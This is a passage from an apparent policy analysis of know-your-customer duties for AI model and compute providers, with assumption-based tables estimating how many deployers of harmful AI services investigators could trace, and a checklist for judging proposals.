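A decade of new rules brought no visible improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the study in 2020 and 2021. The share of enquiries that produced an offer with no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the decline may not be real. Governments had meanwhile set up public registers of company owners, but many did not ask for proof, and the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

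### Penalties and legal protection

The experiment suggests that a legal penalty achieves little unless somebody checks for compliance. A regulator could copy the method by sending model and compute providers requests from invented customers and fining those that skip the identity check. This would be much cheaper than inspecting every company's files, and it would find sellers that a complaint-based system misses.

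Companies also need a reason to cooperate beyond avoiding fines. A KYC law could copy the safe harbour in copyright law and protect a seller that verified its customer, kept the records and answered valid requests. A seller that did none of this would risk liability for harm done by a customer nobody can find. The protection should end once a company has good evidence of abuse and does nothing. Otherwise critics would be right to object that the law rewards paperwork.

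### An estimate of what the duty would close

How much of the attribution gap would all this close? Nobody has the data to say, but a rough calculation shows how the parts fit together. For each kind of deployer, the share that investigators can trace is:

share of harmful deployments × chance that someone finds the service × chance that a record exists × chance that the record is true × chance that the holder discloses it

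All the numbers in the next table are assumptions. Two are loosely based on domain-name data. NORC could confirm just under half of the records that registrants had entered themselves, and registrars disclosed between roughly a quarter and four-fifths of the requested data, depending on the channel. The rest are guesses. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies under a know-your-customer duty.

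| Kind of deployer | Share | Service found | Record exists | Record true | Record disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through a model API | 30% | 50% | 70% → 80% | 50% → 75% | 40% |
| Through a reseller or app | 20% | 40% | 25% → 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Open-weight model, rented machine | 30% | 40% | 50% → 80% | 50% → 75% | 40% |
| Open-weight model, own machine | 20% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 40% |

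The API duty changes the rows for direct customers and for resellers and apps, and the compute duty changes the row for rented machines. With no duty, the estimate for direct customers is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.021, or 21 traced deployers per 1,000 harmful deployments. An API duty raises this to 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.036, or 36 per 1,000.

| Traced per 1,000 harmful deployments | No duty | API duty | Compute duty | Both |
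|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through a model API | 21 | 36 | 21 | 36 |
| Through a reseller or app | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Open-weight model, rented machine | 12 | 12 | 29 | 29 |
| Open-weight model, own machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **59** | **57** | **76** |

On these assumptions, the two duties together nearly double the number of deployers traced, but more than 92% remain untraced. The compute duty in the table applies to every rental of an AI chip. A duty that applied only above a high compute threshold would leave the total traced at about 40.

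The calculation weights all deployments equally, although one nudify operator can harm thousands of people and a harasser may harm one. Counting victims instead of deployments would make the compute duty look better. The calculation also leaves out domain and payment records, which give investigators extra chances to trace a website's operator.

### If some deployers move

A duty would also change what deployers do. Suppose a quarter of the deployers whose suppliers come under a duty switch to open-weight models on their own machines, where investigators have only a 10% chance of finding them. The total falls from 59 to 50 with an API duty, from 57 to 51 with a compute duty, and from 76 to 61 with both.

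The duties would still be better than nothing, because with both in force, nearly 60% of the affected deployers would have to move before investigators traced fewer people than they do with no duty. Moving would probably reduce tracing by less than the calculation implies, because the people most likely to move already use false names and investigators would not have traced them anyway. Open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, though, so deployers would lose little quality by moving.

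### The assumption that matters most

The next table starts from the total of 76 with both duties and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Low value | Traced per 1,000 | High value | Traced per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record disclosed | 26% | 49 | 80% | 152 |
| Service found | Half the original chances | 38 | One and a half times the original chances | 114 |
| Affected deployers who move to their own machines | 60% | 39 | None | 76 |
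| Record true, direct customers and rented machines | 50% | 54 | 90% | 89 |
| Record exists, direct customers and rented machines | 50% | 52 | 90% | 84 |

Disclosure makes the most difference, partly because it applies to every kind of deployer and has the most room to improve. Raising it to 80% with no KYC duty would trace 80 deployers per 1,000, slightly more than both duties would trace with disclosure at 40%. Combining both duties with 80% disclosure would trace 152. Passing both duties while disclosure stays at 40% would add 36 traced deployers per 1,000, about a third of the 112 gained by also raising disclosure.

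The disclosure range comes from domain registrars, which may not behave like AI companies, and the 80% comes from a few requests to one company that works to educate its requesters. The chance of finding the service is the least certain figure. If it were half as high, both duties together would trace slightly fewer people than the original estimate gives with neither. A watermark or shared detection tool that helps find the service could therefore matter as much as a passport check.

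### Questions to ask about a proposal

- **Does it cover someone who rents one chip for a day?** If a threshold excludes that customer, the proposal is about training powerful models and will do little for victims of harassment or fraud.
- **Can the seller still connect an output to an account when the complaint arrives?** Try it on the headteacher's case, in which investigators identified the model on day 36.
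- **Who tests whether sellers do the checks?** Look for a named regulator with a budget for test purchases.
- **How does a victim without a lawyer get an answer, and how long does it take?** If only the police can ask, find out how many complaints the police take up.
- **Who holds the name, and what else does that holder know about the customer?** The best answer is a body that never sees the prompts.
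- **Which honest people would fail the check?** Refugees and people without bank accounts need another route, and somebody has to hear appeals.
- **Where would a deployer go after a refusal?** The proposal should say something about resellers, foreign providers and open-weight models, even if it can't stop people using them.
- **What happens to records of customers who did nothing wrong?** There should be a deletion date and a ban on other uses.
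- **What will the public be able to count after two years?** The most useful figures are the number of requests, the share that produced a name, and the share of those names that turned out to be right.
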